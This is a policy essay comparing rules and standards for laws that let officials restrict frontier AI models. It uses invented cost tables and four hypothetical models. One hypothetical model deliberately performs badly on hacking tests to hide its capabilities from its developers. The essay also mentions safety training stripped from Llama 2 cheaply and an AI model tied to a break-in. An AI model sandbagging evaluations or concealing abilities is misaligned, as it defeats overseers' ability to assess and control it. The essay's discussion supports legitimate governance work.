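Lawyers call a law a "rule" if the legislature settles its content in advance, and a "standard" if the legislature leaves the content to whoever applies it. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. "More than 50 people" in the FRONTIER Act works as a rule, although the words "foreseeable and material" beside it are a standard. "National security" is a standard that gives the official applying it very little guidance.

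In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974) compared the costs of precise rules and broad standards. A precise rule costs more to write, because legislators have to gather information and agree on the details, but less to obey and enforce. It also forbids some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct. A speed limit may stop a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road, for example, but let a reckless one do 50 in fog. These errors become more common as the conduct being regulated becomes more varied or changes faster.

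Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, put more weight on how often a question comes up. Either the legislature works out what the law requires beforehand, or an official or judge does so afterwards. If thousands of similar cases will arise, working it out once, in advance, takes less effort. If there will be only a few, varied cases, legislators may waste effort on situations that never happen. Kaplow also pointed out that rules needn't be cruder than standards, since a rule can have many exceptions and a judge can apply a standard without much thought.

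There are two reasons to prefer a standard for restricting frontier models. The United States has roughly five frontier developers, so officials would make few decisions, and next year's model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has described yet. But a developer spends billions of dollars before any official decides anything, so it has a lot to gain from knowing the law in advance, which is a reason to prefer a rule. Frequency also favours a rule for incident reports, because a company might have to decide every week whether an event must be reported.

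Writing such a rule can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan (2026) gives this example in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on an OpenAI proposal, and expects a similar dispute over the phrase "critical safety incident" in AI law. A statute that leaves the precise definition for later can have the drawbacks of both approaches in the meantime, because companies don't know what to report and officials can't easily punish them for not reporting it.

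A narrow definition can also be imprecise. OpenAI's proposal covers only severe dangers, but Khan points out that loss of control and AI that improves itself have no accepted measurement. Companies can also aim to fall just short of a numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This is a bigger problem for coverage thresholds than for harm thresholds, because a developer can train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations but can't limit the number of people an attack injures to 49.

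### Adding up the mistakes

In an example with invented numbers, developers finish 100 new models, 10 of which are dangerous. Under a broad definition, officials restrict 9 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Under a narrow definition, they restrict 5 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. Restricting a harmless model costs its developer and users $500 million.

Every model is also delayed while officials apply the definition, at a cost of $1 million a day. The delay is 30 days under the broad definition, because developers and officials argue about what it means, and 10 days under the narrow one.

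The loss from releasing a dangerous model depends on whether the developer can withdraw it. Suppose the average loss is $2 billion if the developer hosts the model, because it can shut off access when trouble starts, and $10 billion if it publishes the weights, because it can't control the copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. So even if a model passes its evaluation, altered versions that would have failed may circulate soon after its weights are published.

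| | Hosted, broad | Hosted, narrow | Open weights, broad | Open weights, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 1 × $2 billion = $2 billion | 5 × $2 billion = $10 billion | 1 × $10 billion = $10 billion | 5 × $10 billion = $50 billion |
| Harmless models restricted | 18 × $0.5 billion = $9 billion | 2 × $0.5 billion = $1 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Delay | $3 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
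| Total | $14 billion | $12 billion | $22 billion | $52 billion |

The narrow definition is better by $2 billion for hosted models, and the broad one is better by $30 billion for open-weight models. Which definition is better changes when the cost of releasing a dangerous model reaches $2.5 billion.

The other assumptions matter less for open weights. Wrongly restricting an open-weight model could deprive researchers and hospitals of uses that a hosted model can't match. Even if that raised the cost of the mistake from $500 million to $1 billion, the broad definition would still be better by $22 billion. Delay matters more for hosted models, where the totals are close. If officials could apply the broad definition in 10 days, the two definitions would cost the same.

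The table does not account for officials acting in bad faith. The Center for American Progress warns that under the present secretive arrangement, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to the latest models before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but a definition that officials can stretch would make such favouritism easier to hide.

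Suppose a government might use its power over AI models to stay in office, and that this would cost the country $400 billion. If the chance of this is 10% under the broad definition and 1% under the narrow one, it adds $40 billion to the expected cost of the broad definition and $4 billion to that of the narrow one. The narrow definition then has the lower total even for open weights, at $56 billion compared with $62 billion. These probabilities can therefore determine which definition is better, but nobody can estimate them with any confidence.

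Both worries are about mistakes that may be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall published weights, so a legislator who fears a dangerous release wants officials to act early, on weak evidence if necessary. A government that has used AI to entrench itself may have removed the people who would have corrected it, so a legislator who fears this wants to make officials prove their case to someone independent before acting. Requiring more proof reduces the political danger but increases the danger from released weights, so two people who both think AI is extremely powerful can reasonably want opposite definitions.

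### Four invented models

An American company has built four models, each trained with enough computing power to pass every coverage threshold. It offers the first three as hosted services in the United States and the EU.

- The flaw-finding model is the familiar one that hospitals want for defence and criminals want for attacks. No attack has happened yet.
- The chemical model gives expert help with nerve agents. Testers expect a terrorist group to use it in a single attack that kills about 40 people.
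- The voter model writes personalised lies, which political consultants are already sending to millions of people. It causes no physical harm.
- The internal model writes code for the company's own engineers. They have found evidence that it deliberately performs badly when they test its hacking ability.

The table shows whether anyone could use each power now. The U.S. Senate bill by Schiff and Banks gives the government no power to restrict a model, so "yes" in its row means only that rival companies could lawfully agree to delay one.

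| Test | Flaw-finding model | Chemical model | Voter model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended security ground, as used in June 2026 (executive practice) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | No, because no incident has occurred | No, because no incident has occurred | Disputed | Disputed |
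| EU AI Act's definition (law) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Schiff-Banks list (Senate bill) | Yes | Yes | Only if a hostile state is involved | Yes |

**The flaw-finding model.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends on how large a single attack could be and how soon it might happen. The 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran into the billions, but much of that was lost business, which may not count as damage to property. The Secretary of Commerce would probably need evidence that an attack could injure patients or would destroy far more data and equipment than WannaCry did.

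For this model, the choice of remedy matters more than the definition. Blocking it completely would leave hospitals without a useful defence. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, proposes releasing powerful models in tiers, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get them first. Tiered release would suit this model well. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order it, and proportionality would push the European Commission towards it.

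**The chemical model.** Forty deaths is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50, but the bill also counts serious injuries. When a cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, it killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. An attack that killed 40 people would very likely injure at least 11 others seriously, which would bring the total above 50. The testers' figure is also an average. If they think there is a one-in-three chance of more than 50 deaths, the risk of passing the threshold is surely material. The Secretary would still have to show that the risk was imminent, which could be hard if the group hadn't yet bought any chemicals.

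The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower minimum, 10 deaths, but it would protect these 40 people less because officials would have to wait for the attack before acting. The EU definition has no minimum, and help with chemical weapons is one of the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies.

**The voter model.** An official could reasonably call mass deception a threat to national security if a foreign intelligence service were behind it. The argument is weaker if the consultants are American, and an order aimed at the political content of the lies would probably violate the First Amendment. In Europe, the Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the developer could deny that the lies affect the EU market, or argue that older models persuade people just as well. The Schiff-Banks list would cover the model only if a country such as China or Russia, or an entity controlled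 by one, were using it.

The dispute under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is about who intended the lies. The bill covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context". If the developer had told the model not to deceive voters and the consultants found a way around that instruction, officials could argue that the bill applies because an election is a high-stakes context. The developer would answer that the model pursued the goal its users gave it.

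The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover this model, which may be an advantage. The Secretary of Commerce serves a president whose party is competing in the election, so a power to suspend models for misleading voters would be easy to abuse. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. But it leaves laws that apply to everyone in force, so prosecutors could still use state fraud and election laws against the consultants.

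**The internal model.** An export order like the one in June could stop the company's foreign employees from using the model, but not its American engineers. The EU definition covers loss of control, but the Commission can restrict only models on the market, which usually excludes those used purely internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to describing the problem, because it counts a model's concealing a capability from a monitoring mechanism as an incident even if the model does no harm. But the bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, and this company has never offered the model to anyone. The Secretary of Homeland Security might be able to fix that without Congress, since the bill requires yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and technology. Even then, the bill would exclude a model that hides its abilities by failing tests on purpose,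 because it excludes anything that happens in structured testing.

The exclusion in the FRONTIER Act, drafted by the U.S. House of Representatives, is narrower and covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". A test of hacking ability isn't designed to elicit deception, so the company might have to report what its engineers found if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. To suspend the model, however, the Secretary would need to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is difficult when the model is hiding how capable it is.

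Officials may not learn about such a model in time. Several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks asked the Treasury Secretary in August about federal oversight of unreleased models. Kelley reported the same month, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, wanted it to include language on containing models.

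The Schiff-Banks list fits the internal model best because it covers deceptive activity during development that makes a model harder to evaluate. The exemption has little practical use here, since a company can stop using its own model without asking anyone. It would matter if several companies found the same behaviour and wanted to pause together.

### A general clause with a list

None of the five tests handles all four models well, so drafters might combine them. President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 shows one way. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order had a general clause describing models that are good at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety", followed by three examples: making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks,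 and escaping human control through deception. The order didn't use this clause to decide who had to report to the government. For general-purpose models, that depended only on training compute until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. A law that used the clause to block models would need safeguards against officials interpreting it too broadly.

One safeguard is to require more proof, or a more independent decision-maker, for dangers outside the list. For example, a statute could read: "The Secretary may restrict a model that creates a serious risk of a chemical or biological attack, a major cyberattack or loss of control. For any other risk to human life of comparable severity, the Secretary must first obtain a court order." Officials could act quickly on the chemical model and, if the likely attacks were large enough, on the flaw-finding model. They could still respond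 to a danger nobody had foreseen, but a judge would first have to agree that it was as serious as the listed ones.

The voter model would remain outside the clause because it doesn't threaten life. For the internal model, a legislator could add a milder power that applies to concealment alone, such as requiring the company to let outside experts examine the model before using it further. The public would lose nothing, so there is less reason to require proof of a catastrophe.

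### A broad short power and a narrow lasting one

Another compromise is to let officials hold a model briefly on a broad ground but require a narrow one for longer restrictions. The FRONTIER Act has provisional and final orders, but both require an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could allow a 30-day hold based on a documented suspicion of serious harm, and require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk only for anything longer.

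In the earlier example, suppose officials screen all 100 models in 10 days and hold the same 27 that the broad definition caught. They spend the next 30 days testing those models closely, then keep restrictions on 8 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. They lift the restrictions on the other dangerous model they held, and the one the screening missed stays unrestricted.

| | Hosted models | Open weights |
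|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 2 × $2 billion = $4 billion | 2 × $10 billion = $20 billion |
| Harmless models restricted | 2 × $0.5 billion = $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Delay | $1 billion for screening + $0.8 billion for the holds | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Broad definition alone | $14 billion | $22 billion |
| Narrow definition alone | $12 billion | $52 billion |

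For hosted models, the combination works much better than either definition alone. For open weights, it works about as well as the broad definition. It should also reduce the danger of political abuse, because an official with no reason beyond dislike of a company would have to lift the restriction on its model after 30 days. Some danger would remain, since 30 days is a long time just before an election.

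Most of the gain comes from what officials learn during the hold. If they learned nothing, they would have to guess which of the 27 models to release. Sexton writes that the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, is too small to assess models reliably, and asks Congress to give the center at least $100 million a year.

The law also has to provide for the centre missing its deadline. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if the centre didn't finish in time. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. But if a missed deadline blocked the release, an agency would have little reason to hurry. The best default probably depends on whether the release is reversible. A hosted model could go ahead when time ran out,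 because the developer can withdraw it later. For open weights, officials could get one extension of fixed length and then have to persuade a judge to delay the release further.

### Expiry dates and overrides

Sexton wants every decision on a release to be temporary and as reversible as possible. An expiry date makes officials look at the evidence again and ends forgotten restrictions. It is a weaker check if the same official can renew the order indefinitely, as the FRONTIER Act allows. Congress could make later renewals harder to get, for instance by letting the Secretary approve the first but requiring a judge to approve the rest.

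Expiry dates work less well for open weights. If an order lapses because an official missed a deadline, the developer can publish the weights immediately, and a new order the next day would come too late. Requiring developers to give short notice before publishing would reduce this risk.

The Center for American Progress would give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but that power would be weaker than it sounds. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border, Trump vetoed the resolution and it failed. A restriction that ends automatically unless Congress approves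 it would avoid the veto, because the president would need votes in Congress to keep it in place.

Legislators could also put an expiry date on the definition itself, so that Congress would have to reconsider it as AI changed. This is risky because Congress is slow. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If a definition expired during such a delay, officials might go back to using export controls. It seems safer to make the orders expire but keep the power to issue them.

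Sexton's main proposal goes further than these by requiring every frontier model to pass a review before release. Sexton observes that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it, which is a real gap, especially for open weights. But the memo's central question, "Is this model safe to release?", leaves the required level of safety undefined. Because the review would apply to every model, a vague standard would cause far more wrongful restrictions than a vague emergency power that officials rarely used. Kaplow's argument about frequency applies here too, since defining the standard in advance becomes more worthwhile as officials have to judge more models.

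Officials might also avoid all of these safeguards by asking companies to hold a model back, as they did with GPT-5.6. The Schiff-Banks bill could make this easier. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) says the bill's exemption would cover agreements made through bodies such as the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. If officials there encouraged three companies to delay a model, the delay would count as a private agreement, with no expiry date and no published reasons. Congress could prevent this by treating any delay that officials request as a government order.
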